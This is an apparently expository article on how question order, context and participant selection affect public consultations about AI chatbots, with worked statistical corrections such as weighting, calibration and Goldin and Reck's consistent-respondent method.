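The sample was also unusually enthusiastic about AI. Twenty-nine per cent of participants were more excited than concerned, compared with 10% in a 2023 Pew survey, and only 19% were more concerned than excited, compared with 52%. The lowest support in any group the researchers examined, including groups defined by attitude to AI, was between 92% and 96%, so the imbalance probably did not raise overall support by much. However, the margin of error accounts only for chance in who took part, not for any effect of the questions that came before the vote.

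The study also deliberately ordered the questions for its experts. They first said whether they personally supported a rule, then judged whether it would help to achieve each objective, and finally rated its importance. Konya and colleagues expected the middle task to change how the experts saw the rule. The final ratings were a better guide to which rules would be useful for scoring chatbot responses (average correlation 0.29) than the initial ones (−0.17). Both correlations are weak, and the first question asked about support while the last asked about importance, so order may not explain the difference.

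### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative forum gives people more time and lets them talk to one another. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on how AI chatbots should treat their users. The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

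Participants answered a questionnaire and received briefing material with arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. Over a weekend, they met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers and prompted quiet people to talk. The groups also agreed on questions to put to panels of experts. Afterwards, participants answered the questions about the proposals again. They rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

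Another 1,108 people formed a control group. They answered both questionnaires but received no briefing material and took no part in the discussions. Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's average change from the participants' average change, a method called difference in differences. This matters for a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user:

| Country | Change among participants | Change in control group | Difference |
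|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, about half of the apparent effect also occurred among people who had not attended, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. It was significant in the other three countries.

Most effects were smaller. Across 36 proposals in four countries, 30 of the 144 differences were statistically significant, compared with about seven expected by chance. The largest was the Brazilian result in the table, a little over one point on an eleven-point scale. The forum therefore seems to have had a real but limited influence on average opinion.

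The control group is a great strength of this study, but the comparison is weaker than in a true experiment. Chang and colleagues do not say that they assigned people to the two groups at random. Only 39% of those invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second questionnaire, so the forum's participants may have been keener or had more free time. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event.

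The largest German effect was on whether chatbots should draw mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' score rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49. The difference in differences was 1.01 points, but more than half of it came from the fall in the control group, which the discussion cannot have caused. Subtracting that fall gives the right estimate if participants would have changed in the same way without the forum. But the two groups started apart and moved towards each other, and some of that movement may have been chance.

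Small groups add another unintended influence. Everyone had the same agenda and briefing material, but each group heard different speakers, and a persuasive person who spoke early could have affected the rest of the group. The significance tests assume that participants answered independently, so if members of the same group influenced one another, the results are less certain than the tests indicate.

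### People who had and had not used chatbots

About 60% of the participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum. Users and non-users generally had similar opinions, though non-users tended to be more cautious. The widest gaps were in the United States, where users were 20 to 30 points more likely to support letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romantic relationships.

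The gaps generally narrowed after the discussions, often because each side moved towards the other. But in Brazil, for example, the gap widened on whether chatbots should be allowed to give responses that some people might find offensive, as long as users know about it, largely because non-users became less supportive.

The gap between users and non-users may have narrowed because everyone had now read the same material and heard from people with different experiences, or because many non-users had tried a chatbot by then. The share of participants who had used one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the study. Chang and colleagues do not compare users and non-users in the control group in the same way, so it is unclear how much the gap would have narrowed without the forum.

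### How the first questionnaire can affect the second

Organisers ask the same questions before and after the discussion to measure change, but answering the first questionnaire can itself affect answers to the second. Someone who has never considered whether a chatbot should imitate a human may form an opinion while answering, then think or read about the subject before being asked again. People may also remember what they said and want to stand by it, which would hide some of the effect of the discussion.

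This makes opinions that did not change harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues regard them as considered judgements, because people kept them after hearing the opposing arguments. That may often be right, but some people may have repeated an answer because they had already committed to it.

The control group's answers suggest that something other than the discussion had some influence. Its average rating changed significantly in 13 of the 144 comparisons, when about seven would be expected by chance. The cause could be the first questionnaire or news about AI in the weeks between the two questionnaires, but the excess is small enough that it might be luck.

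Difference in differences removes any effect of the first questionnaire that is the same in both groups, but not an effect that occurs only when people go on to read the briefing material or join the discussion. For example, the first questionnaire asked what it means for a chatbot to have "hallucinations", and the briefing material contained the answer. Someone who had been unable to answer might have looked out for the term while reading. The share of correct answers later rose by 7 to 21 points, depending on the country. People evidently learned something, but they might have learned less without the first questionnaire.

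The same could happen with opinions. A participant who has already rated a proposal about romantic relationships with chatbots may listen more closely when the subject comes up, or arrive ready to defend that rating. Everyone in the forum had answered the first questionnaire, so the measured effect of the discussion includes any influence the questionnaire had. Separating the two would require additional groups that answer only at the end.

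## Why samples with different priming cannot be compared directly

In the Meta forum, the control group had answered the same first questionnaire as the participants, which safeguarded the comparison between them. Organisers often want to compare groups that answered different questions beforehand, such as this year's participants and last year's, or participants in two different countries.

### One gap with two causes

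Let Y(c) be the answer that a person would give in context c. For a yes-no question, count yes as 1 and no as 0, so that a sample's average answer is the share who say yes. Sample A answers in context a and sample B in context b. Write A(a) for sample A's average in context a, and B(b) for sample B's average in context b. Organisers see the gap B(b) − A(a), which equals

[B(a) − A(a)] + [B(b) − B(a)].

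When sample A answers in context a and sample B answers in context b, the gap between their averages, B(b) − A(a), has two parts. The first is the difference between the two groups in the same context, B(a) − A(a), where B(a) is the average that sample B would have given in context a. The second is the effect of the context on sample B, B(b) − B(a). Nobody asked sample B in context a, so B(a) is unknown and we can't calculate either part from the gap alone. A gap of 17 points could consist of 17 points of difference between the groups and no context effect, or 4 and 13, or −3 and 20. Larger samples would give a more precise estimate of the total gap but would not help to divide it.

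In an invented example, two consultations ask whether an AI assistant should refuse to advise on doses of medicine. One asks the question in a neutral context, and its sample (Sample A) is half younger and half older people. The other first asks how worried people are about patients coming to harm, and its sample (Sample B) is 30% younger and 70% older. The table gives the support for refusal in each context.

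| | Neutral context | After the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 40% | 60% |
| Older people | 60% | 70% |
| Sample A | **50%** | 65% |
| Sample B | 54% | **67%** |

The organisers see only the two figures in bold, which are 17 points apart. With 1,000 people in each sample, that gap is nearly eight times its standard error, so chance cannot explain it. The organisers could then correct for the excess of older people in sample B by weighting it so that younger people count for half. This lowers its figure to 65%, removing 2 of the 17 points. The remaining 15 are all due to context, since a sample that was actually half young would also have given 65% after the harm question.

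Weighting by age could not have closed the gap, because it only changes how much the younger people's 60% support and the older people's 70% count towards sample B's average. Even if the organisers counted only the younger people, sample B would still show 60% support.

The size of each part also depends on which context serves as the reference. In the neutral context the samples differ by 4 points, so the other 13 come from the effect of context on sample B. After the harm question they differ by 2, so the other 15 come from its effect on sample A. The harm question moved younger people by 20 points and older people by 10, which halved the difference between the generations. When a context affects some people more than others, the difference between two groups depends on the context in which they are asked.

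The same published results could also arise without a context effect if Sample B came from a more cautious country, where 60% of younger people and 70% of older people favour the rule whatever question comes before it. Different contexts can also hide a real difference. If one consultation surveyed only younger people and asked the harm question first, and another surveyed only older people in the neutral context, both would report 60% support, even though the generations are 20 points apart in a neutral context.

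### Gallup's political questions

A survey of well-being shows that the effect of context can be large compared with the changes analysts hope to measure. On 2 January 2008 the polling company Gallup began telephoning 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day and asking them to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. The economist Angus Deaton used about a million of these interviews in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans* (2012) to trace how the ratings changed during the recession.

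The results were puzzling at first because Americans appeared to have more than recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest change in three years was a jump on 6 April 2009, though nothing happened that day that could explain it. According to Deaton, a rise of that size would have required income per head to more than double.

The cause was in the questionnaire. Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup had put political questions at the start of the interview, immediately before the ladder. From 6 January 2009, it asked only a random half of each day's sample these questions, and the other half started with the ladder. Over the next three months, asking the political questions first lowered the average rating by about 0.6 of a rung.

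Deaton compared the effect of the political questions with the expected effect of the recession. Based on the differences between richer and poorer people, and between the employed and the unemployed, a 5% fall in income and a rise of five percentage points in unemployment would lower the national average by 0.06 of a rung. The political questions lowered it by about ten times as much, a drop that unemployment alone would cause only if three quarters of the population lost their jobs.

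On 6 April Gallup added a question between the political ones and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal lives. The gap between the two halves of the sample fell to less than 0.1 of a rung, which produced the mysterious jump. In August it dropped a question about whether people were satisfied with the way things were going in the country, leaving one on approval of President Obama. After that, the two halves' averages were indistinguishable.

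The political questions affected later answers as well as the ladder. About 16 questions later, most of them about health, people who were asked about politics first were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were also slightly more likely to report stress, though no less likely to report happiness or enjoyment. Many of the classic experiments paired closely related questions, but here questions about politicians changed how people rated their own lives.

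Gallup later revised its figures for 2008, using people's answers to other questions to estimate what they would have said without the political ones. The revision raised the average from 6.5 to 6.8 and the share of Americans classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%. The average rose by only about half as much as the 2009 experiment might suggest, so it is still quite uncertain what people would have said in 2008 without the political questions.

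Gallup concluded that the broad trend still held, with 2008 the worst year it had measured. But Deaton's corrected series reversed one important finding. It showed that life ratings had not returned to their January 2008 level by the end of 2010. Both can be true because January 2008 came well before the worst of the crisis.

Changing the questions before the ladder distorted the trend, even though the samples were large, random and drawn from the same population throughout, and Gallup's statisticians knew about order effects. This evidence concerns well-being, so the 0.6 figure does not measure how far answers would shift in an AI consultation, but the same reasoning applies to any consultation that runs more than once.

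### Trends across the Global Dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, the best-known repeated consultation on AI. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports, for example, that 55% of people trust AI chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that build them.

According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, sessions last 15 to 60 minutes and include a core set of questions that is repeated every round so that organisers can follow opinion over time. They also include scenarios and questions from partner organisations. Some dialogues concentrate on a particular decision or topic, such as AI companions, children's use of AI, or jobs.

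Neither account describes what comes before the repeated questions. If they always open the session, the rest of the material cannot affect the answers, although the invitation still might. If they come later, a question about trust in chatbots may follow a discussion of loneliness in one round and of job losses in another. A change in reported trust between the rounds would then combine a change in opinion with the effect of a different context, as happened with Gallup's ladder.

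The ninth round, on AI and democracy, shows how this could happen. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 48.7% of participants said one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was the belief that their view would change nothing. After giving that answer, someone may think less of elected representatives and find a chatbot more trustworthy by comparison. Participants also read and voted on one another's ideas, which would differ from round to round even if the organisers' questions stayed the same.

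The organisation is more open about its samples than about its question order. It reports that the 1,103 participants in that round came from an online recruitment service, that 67% were under 35, and that the round was not a nationally representative poll. It also publishes a measure of representativeness for every round. Readers can therefore judge whether a change in the sample might explain a change in the results, but they would need the question order to judge whether a change in context might explain it.

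The World Bank warns users of its Country Surveys that differences between surveys can reflect changes in attitudes, in who responded, or in the questionnaire. To limit the questionnaire's influence, it compares only questions with similar response scales. Gallup's ladder had the same scale throughout, so that precaution would not have helped there.

Trends from the Global Dialogues may still be real. If trust rose steadily over seven rounds on seven different topics, context would be an unlikely explanation, because each new topic would have to raise trust more than the one before it. Context could more easily explain a jump between two neighbouring rounds. The project aims to publish its data openly, so other researchers could check whether a jump coincides with a change in the preceding questions, if the files record the question order.

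### Returning and new participants in CoVal

Two groups can also differ in context because one has taken part before. After compiling their rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues ran a follow-up study to test whether rubric scores would predict how people ranked new responses. They used 140 of the original prompts and recruited 685 people from the first study and 297 new participants.

In the follow-up, everyone did the same task, which was to rank three responses to each prompt: the one the original participants had liked best, a version rewritten to satisfy more of the rubric, and a version rewritten to be clearer and more helpful in general. In both groups, and for both the full and the shortened rubrics, people preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time.

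The returning participants saw only prompts they had already worked on in the first study, and one of the three responses was familiar to them. The new participants had not seen the prompts or responses before. They also came from 31 countries, while participants in the original study came from 19.

The similar results are good evidence that rubrics written by one set of people can predict the choices of another, which is what Hitzig and colleagues wanted to test. They are weaker evidence that the earlier tasks had no lasting effect. Having rated the criteria before could have made the returning participants' rankings fit the rubrics better, while the difference in countries could have made the new participants easier to predict. These two influences would cancel out only by coincidence, but the design cannot rule that out. Giving returning participants some unfamiliar prompts as well would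 have allowed a comparison within the same people.

A second pair of figures from the project is even harder to compare. Hitzig and colleagues calculated the share of response pairs that the rubric score and the crowd's combined ranking put in the same order. For the full rubrics, this share was 0.61 in the original study and 0.75 in the follow-up, and for the shortened rubrics it was 0.58 and 0.76. A reader might take the increase to mean that the rubrics worked better on new responses, or that people had come to agree with the criteria after thinking about them.

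Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing the figures directly, because people ranked four responses with widely spread scores in the original study and three with closer scores in the follow-up. If anything, the wider spread should have favoured the original study, since they also found that rubric scores predict preferences better when they are further apart. The rubrics also came from people who had just seen the original responses, which is another reason to expect a closer match in the original study.

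Something else must have outweighed these advantages. The follow-up used a response rewritten to satisfy the rubric, and more people may have ranked each prompt, which would make the combined ranking less affected by chance. Earlier exposure to the criteria may also have contributed. With so many differences between the two studies, the rise of 14 to 18 points can't be attributed to any one of them.

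### The same questionnaire for every group

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by asking every group the same questions in the same way. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) gave the same survey to 743 people chosen to resemble the US population, 755 people who do paid online tasks, and 175 people who develop AI.

All three groups did the same tasks in the same order. After an introduction to AI, participants chose the five most important values from a list of 12 that included privacy, fairness and safety. They then rated values in particular situations, such as a clinic using AI to predict disease. Finally, they said what developers should do when two values conflict. The AI practitioners rated the values as less important on average than the representative sample did. They were also more likely to prioritize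 fairness, while the representative sample put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance.

In the notation above, every group answered in context a, so the context term cancels out and the gap is a difference between the groups, measured in that context. The survey explained each value in a sentence or two, which may have influenced members of the public more than people who already worked with these ideas. Without the explanations, the gap between practitioners and the public could be wider or narrower, just as the gap between the generations in the invented example fell from 20 points to 10.

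Research on well-being confirms that the same earlier questions can affect groups differently. Deaton and Stone (2016), in *Understanding context effects for a measure of life evaluation*, found that a question about the direction of the country lowered people's ratings of their lives only if they disapproved of that direction. Asking about President Obama's performance raised the ratings of African Americans. The political questions also shifted comparisons between age groups in favour of the elderly and changed which groups appeared better off. Stark and colleagues found that question order hardly affected the ranking of countries, so rankings can be stable, but organisers cannot assume that they will be.

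When a question's effect depends on how people answer it, the same questionnaire can create a difference between groups that would otherwise agree. Suppose a consultation first asks, "Has a chatbot ever given you wrong information?" The question raises support for a strict rule by 20 points among people who say yes and has no effect on anyone else. Support then rises by 12 points in a country where 60% say yes, but by only 2 points in a country where hardly anyone uses chatbots and 10% say yes. The two countries will appear to be 10 points apart even if support would have been the same in both without the first question.

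Gallup faces a similar problem in its 2026 World Poll, which asks about AI in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, describe interviews about draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most participants took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". Defining AI abstractly, as computers doing things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it helped them.

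Gallup defined AI by what people commonly use it for, such as writing text and answering questions, and named AI tools that differ from country to country. Lau and Nugroho do not discuss priming, but any definition with examples gives people something to think about before they answer. Someone who uses the named tool at work may think of the time it saved them, while someone who has never used it may think of a news story about job losses. Naming the same tools everywhere would have kept the wording the same, but some people would not have recognised the names. Tailoring the examples makes people's understanding more similar but gives them different things to think about, so neither choice guarantees that people answer in an equivalent context.

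Gallup also asks whether people have heard of AI and skips the questions on use and attitudes for those who have not. This avoids collecting guesses, but the results then cover nearly everyone in some countries and a smaller, probably better-informed group in others. Results can therefore differ between countries because of who answers, in addition to any difference in context.

The interviews also suggest that many people have mixed feelings about AI. When asked whether AI made them hopeful or worried, many participants said both, and one woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-no questions about different feelings. According to Tourangeau and Rasinski, earlier questions most influence people with mixed views, so the same earlier question may shift answers more in countries with more such people. The 48 interviews can't show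 how common mixed feelings are in each country, but the World Poll's separate questions may give some idea.

### When a comparison is sound

It is safest to compare samples that answered in the same context, including the invitation, instructions and earlier questions. The context can vary from person to person if organisers randomise the order in the same way for both samples, because each sample then gets the same mixture of contexts. The difference between the samples' answers is then an average over that mixture. Organisers should still describe it as a difference found in the contexts they used, unless they have evidence that it would be similar in others.

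Asking the same earlier questions in every round helps when measuring a trend, but only if their effect stays the same. Gallup attributed the effect of its political questions partly to the political environment of the time, and the same questions might have distorted the answers less when politicians were more popular. A question about a recent AI accident could also have a strong effect one year and little the next. Putting the trend questions first avoids this risk more reliably than keeping the earlier questions the same.

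Samples with different contexts can be compared if a split-ballot experiment has shown that the shift between those contexts is too small to matter. A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show this. If an experiment estimates the shift at 2 points, give or take 6, the true shift could be 8, which is enough to explain most gaps that interest organisers. The experiment also needs to cover the groups in question, since an effect that is negligible among daily chatbot users may be considerable among other people.

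If two groups answer in different contexts, their levels of support may not be comparable, but the changes in those levels might be, provided each group's context stays the same. Suppose support rises from 50% to 55% in one country and from 67% to 80% in another, and each country keeps its own questionnaire. Support rises 8 percentage points more in the second country. A constant context effect cannot explain that difference, because it would shift both of that country's figures equally.

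Sometimes organisers know the direction of an effect but not its size. If a harm-focused question can only raise support for a rule, and the sample that answered it still shows less support than a sample asked in a neutral context, then the difference between the samples in the neutral context must be at least as large as the observed gap. In the invented example, the harm question pushed in the same direction as the gap, so this argument does not help. Organisers would have to estimate the missing figure, B(a), to say how far the two samples disagree.

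## Correcting for order by reweighting and calibration

In the invented example from the previous section, 40% of younger people and 60% of older people wanted an AI assistant to refuse to give advice on doses when they were asked in a neutral context. After a question about harm to patients, the figures were 60% and 70%. If half of the population is young, overall support for refusal is 50% in the neutral context and 65% after the harm question. Statisticians can combine these answers into a single figure in several ways, and the results range from 50% to 65%.

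### Weighting people to match the population

Demographic weighting requires each participant's traits and reliable figures on how common those traits are in the population. Everyone in group g gets the weight

w(g) = P(g) / S(g),

where P(g) is the group's share of the population and S(g) its share of the sample. If only 30% of a sample is young, each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and each older person 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. These weights produce the correction from 67% to 65% in the previous section, which left the effect of the harm question in place. The calculation assumes that people who took part would answer like others of the same age who did not.

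Developers who train models on people's labels can use the same weights. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a simple method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication, in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. If a population divides equally into types A and B, but two thirds of the annotators are type A, the formula gives type A a weight of 0.75 and type B 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 turns them into 1 and 2, so the developer duplicates every type-B label and leaves the type-A labels unchanged.

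Eckman and colleagues tested this in a simulation using tweets that Kern and colleagues had collected. They invented two types of annotator, one 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real annotators to call a tweet offensive, and the other more likely by the same amount. They then trained language models on balanced, unbalanced and corrected sets of labels. Models trained on unbalanced labels gave worse estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive, and the correction reduced the error to roughly that of the balanced set. The correction hardly affected how well the models predicted a simple yes or no. For hate speech, which was much rarer in the data, it brought no clear improvement except on tweets that the annotators had disagreed about.

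In the simulation, an annotator's type was the only source of bias, and the researchers knew everyone's type. In practice, weighting helps only if the traits that organisers record are related to the answers, and that relationship can be weak. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to have different effects in combination. Most of the variance came from differences between the prompts, which people's traits can't explain, so these figures understate how much different kinds of people disagree. Still, weighting on such traits would probably not change the average much. Copying labels doesn't add information either, because counting three people's labels twice doesn't add anyone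 else's opinion.

### Averaging over randomised orders

If organisers have randomly assigned people to different orders, they can give each order equal weight. In the example, the result is (50% + 65%)/2, or 57.5%. Organisers need to know which order each person received, but they don't need to know why order affects answers or treat either order as the correct one.

The economists Goldin and Reck (2018), in *The analysis of survey data with framing effects*, argue that this average is generally not a useful quantity. Suppose that in the example the harm question only moves people towards refusal. Then 50% of the population favours refusal in both contexts, 35% opposes it in both, and the remaining 15% favours it only after the harm question. With half of the people in each context, this 15% contributes 7.5 points of support, regardless of what they would want on reflection. The average treats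 them as evenly divided, which pulls the result towards one half.

That can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. If a rule needs 58% support, it fails with 57.5%. It passes if we count only people whose answer does not depend on the order, because 50 out of 85 of them, or 58.8%, support it.

The average also depends on which contexts the organisers include. If they added a third, with a question about patients who cannot reach a doctor, and support there was 44%, the average would fall to 53%. The organisers cannot decide from the statistics alone whether to include that context. Equal weighting is therefore a good way to compare two consultations that use the same orders, but it is a weak basis for claiming that 57.5% of the public wants the rule.

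### When people have unequal chances of seeing a context

On Polis and similar platforms, software selects each person's next statement, so the chance of seeing a statement in a particular context varies from person to person. Suppose the software shows the harm question first to 80% of younger people but only 20% of older people. Among 1,000 participants, half of them young, 500 would answer after the harm question, and 400 of those would be young. Support among those 500 would be 62%, instead of the 65% expected if half of them were young. Support in the neutral context, where most participants would be older, would be 56% instead of 50%. The harm question would appear to raise support by 6 points when it actually raises it by 15.

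Organisers can correct this by weighting each answer by the inverse of the probability that the person would give it in that context. If π(i,c) is the probability that person i answers in context c, and Y(i) is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimate of support in context c is

Σ Y(i)/π(i,c) ÷ Σ 1/π(i,c),

with both sums taken over the people who answered in context c. After the harm question, each younger person gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each older person 1/0.2, or 5. The 400 younger and 100 older people then count equally, and the estimate returns to 65%. The same calculation for the neutral context returns 50%.

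The software has to log these probabilities as it makes each selection. On Polis, the probabilities depend on the votes other people have cast so far, so they are hard to reconstruct afterwards without the exact selection rule and the timing of every vote. Organisers also have to decide what counts as the same context. With hundreds of statements, hardly any two people see the same sequence, so the definition has to be broad, such as whether a person voted on individual liberty before voting on the common good.

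The method fails if some people had no chance of answering in a context. People who vote before a participant submits a statement can't see it, so organisers can't use weights to learn how it would have influenced them. Very small probabilities are almost as bad, because a person with a 1% chance of answering in their context gets a weight of 100, and a handful of such people can determine the result. Even in the example, the 500 weighted answers after the harm question are only about as informative as 320 equally weighted ones. Participants may also leave before they reach a statement. The software doesn't control this, so organisers have to estimate the probability of staying, and they may get it wrong.

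### Subtracting a measured shift

Calibration means adjusting answers given in one context to estimate what the same people would have said in another. Suppose that everyone in a consultation answered after the harm question, but the organisers want to know their support in a neutral context. They can recruit a bridge sample, a group that they randomly assign to the two contexts, and measure the shift d(g) separately for each age group. The corrected figure is

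Σ P(g) × [support in group g after the harm question − d(g)].

The shifts are 20 points for younger people and 10 for older people, so the result is 0.5 × (60% − 20%) + 0.5 × (70% − 10%), or 50%.

The shifts are themselves estimates. With 200 people for each combination of age group and context, or 800 altogether, the standard error of the combined correction is

½ × √(0.6×0.4/200 + 0.4×0.6/200 + 0.7×0.3/200 + 0.6×0.4/200),

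which is about 3.4 percentage points. The correction alone therefore carries about 7 points of uncertainty either way, and the original survey's sampling error comes on top of that. Halving the 7 points would take 3,200 people.

For many consultations, it is simpler and better to ignore the primed answers and report only the neutral ones. The 400 people in the neutral half of the bridge sample give an estimate of 50%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The organisers can report that figure if those people come from the population they want to describe. A bridge sample is more useful when nobody can question the original group again in a neutral context, for instance because its members took part two years ago.

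The organisers then have to assume, without being able to check, that the shift would have been the same in the original group as in the bridge sample. Gallup's random split in early 2009 was in effect a bridge sample for the 2008 interviews, but Gallup's eventual correction for 2008 was only about half as large as that split suggested.

Measuring a single shift for everyone needs fewer respondents but is less accurate. In the example, the average shift is 15 points. Subtracting it from both groups would give 45% for younger people and 55% for older people, shrinking the real 20-point difference between them to 10. Groups can respond very differently to question order, as Deaton and Stone found with questions about politics. But estimating a separate shift for every small group leaves few people for each estimate.

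Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points may also give an impossible result for a group with a different level of support. If 15% of a third group favoured refusal after the harm question, subtracting 20 points would give −5%. Organisers could adjust the odds instead. The harm question multiplied younger people's odds of favouring refusal by 2.25, from 2:3 to 3:2, and dividing the third group's odds by 2.25 gives support of 7%. Both methods fit the younger group's answers perfectly, so organisers cannot tell from those answers which method is right for other groups.

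*Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* calibrates forty years of Dutch surveys on happiness and life satisfaction without a randomised experiment, by moving the averages of different surveys to a common reference level. This can remove the effect of a constant difference in question order between two surveys, but generally not the effect of a survey changing its own order between waves. The method also would not suit consultations in two countries, because making their averages equal would erase any real disagreement between them.

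### Counting the people whom order does not affect

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, developed a method for yes-no choices that change with some arbitrary feature of the situation, which they call a frame. It requires randomly assigning each person to one of two frames, but only one answer from each person. In an example from their 2018 working paper, an internet company wants to use customers' data, and 40% of customers agree if they have to opt in, while 65% agree if they have to opt out.

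The method assumes that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. If the harm question can only move people towards refusal, the 40% of younger people who favour refusal in the neutral context would also favour it after the harm question. The 40% who oppose it after the harm question would also have opposed it in the neutral context. The other 20% change their answer. Among consistent respondents, those who would give the same answer either way, support is therefore 40 out of 80, or 50%. In general, it is

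Y(0) / [Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)],

where Y(0) is support in the neutral context and Y(1) is support after the harm question. For older people this gives 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. Organisers learn how many consistent respondents there are, and how many of them say yes, without finding out who they are.

Weighting the two age groups to match their shares of the population gives 58%. Without weighting, the figure is 59%, because older people are more often consistent. Treating 58% as the view of the whole population also requires assuming that people who change their answer want the same things, on average, as consistent people of the same age.

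Goldin and Reck think that such assumptions will often fail. Education might influence both what people want and how easily a frame affects them. People with a lot at stake may also choose more carefully, and most of them may prefer the same option. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan, so counting only the consistent employees would have understated its popularity.

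Researchers can sometimes test for such a difference by randomly varying something that makes people easier to influence without changing what they want. Goldin and Reck suggest having some people memorise a ten-digit number. If extra time instead made younger people harder to influence, their support might rise from 40% to 42% in the neutral context and fall from 60% to 52% after the harm question. The share of consistent supporters would then grow by 2 points and the share of consistent opponents by 8, which would suggest that many of the people who change their answer lean against refusal. The test only works if the treatment changes how easily people are influenced, and a 15-second wait made no difference to order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of philosophers.

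Without an assumption about the people who change their answer, the method gives only bounds. The true figure is 50% if none of the 15% really wants refusal and 65% if all of them do. These bounds still assume that the harm question shifts answers in only one direction. If it also turns some people against refusal, by making them think of patients who need advice urgently, the 15-point shift is the net result of movement in both directions. The lower bound is then Y(0) − [1 − Y(1)], or zero if that is negative, and the upper bound is Y(0) + Y(1), or 100% if that is smaller. In the example, the bounds are 15% and 100%, which are too far apart to be useful for a decision.

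A few exceptions have less effect on the estimate for consistent respondents. If 5% of older people go against the general trend, the true share of consistent older people who favour refusal is 55 out of 80, or 69%, while the formula gives 67% and equal weighting gives 65%. Goldin and Reck (2016), in *Framing Effects in Survey Research*, report that the estimate for consistent respondents is generally biased in such cases, but less so than the simple average.

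A more basic assumption is that the earlier question has no bearing on what people want. Goldin and Reck point out that someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not inconsistent, because the season matters to the choice. If some people learned from the harm question about a risk they had overlooked, their changed answer may be the better one, but the method would leave them out. Consistent answers can also be wrong because of something the experiment did not vary, such as an alarming invitation that everyone received.

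### Why the methods disagree

Applied to the same example, the methods give different results because they estimate different quantities:

| Method | Result | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic weighting after the harm question | 65% | The population's support just after it considers harm to patients |
| Equal weighting of the two orders | 57.5% | Average support in an even mixture of the two contexts |
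| Bridge sample | 50% | The population's support in the neutral context |
| Consistent respondents, weighted by age | 58% | What the population wants, if those who change their answer resemble consistent people of the same age |
| Bounds | 50% to 65% | What the population wants, if the harm question pushes in one direction only |

More data would make each result more precise but would not remove the differences between them. The bridge sample gives 50% because the organisers chose the neutral context as their target. If they had chosen the other context, the same data would have given 65%. The table has no row for inverse-probability weighting because that method can recover the figure for either context, or for any mixture of the two.

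The choice of method does not always matter much. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) compares predictions of what share of people would go unvaccinated if they had to choose without a default. Goldin and Reck's method gives 31.5%, simple averaging 32.3%, and a method based on response times 33.8%. If organisers would make the same decision anywhere in that range, they do not need to settle which quantity they want.

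### Removing inconsistent annotators

Goldin and Reck's method never identifies the inconsistent people. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to measure consistency person by person. They argue that before developers combine people's ratings to train a model, they should check whether the ratings express preferences at all. Some annotators may have no opinion, some may form one on the spot, and others may have misunderstood the task. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

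- temporal consistency, whether a person rates the same item similarly on different occasions;
- framing consistency, whether the person gives similar ratings to the same request in different words;
- order consistency, whether the person prefers the same response when two responses swap places;
- cross-item consistency, whether the person's ratings of different items about the same value are correlated.

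For the first three, a person's score is the share of their answer pairs that match. On a scale from 0 to 100, two answers might count as matching if they are within 15 points of each other. Developers can average the four scores or take the lowest, then exclude people with low scores or give their answers less weight in training.

Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first two checks on existing data but report no results for order consistency. That check would detect response-order effects but not the influence of earlier questions.

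The researchers compared 683 pairs of nearly identical items in PRISM, each pair rated by the same person, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). In a much wider pool of pairs, reported in an appendix, the share was 55%. They also examined 44 cases in which the message, response and AI model were identical, and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, 14 a preference formed on the spot, four a mistake and one a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

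Context might explain those three ratings, though it is hard to see what value could. PRISM participants rated up to four responses to the same message, so a greeting could get a low rating beside a warmer one and a high rating beside a clumsy one. Some of the 44 cases may therefore be contrast effects in people whose preferences were stable.

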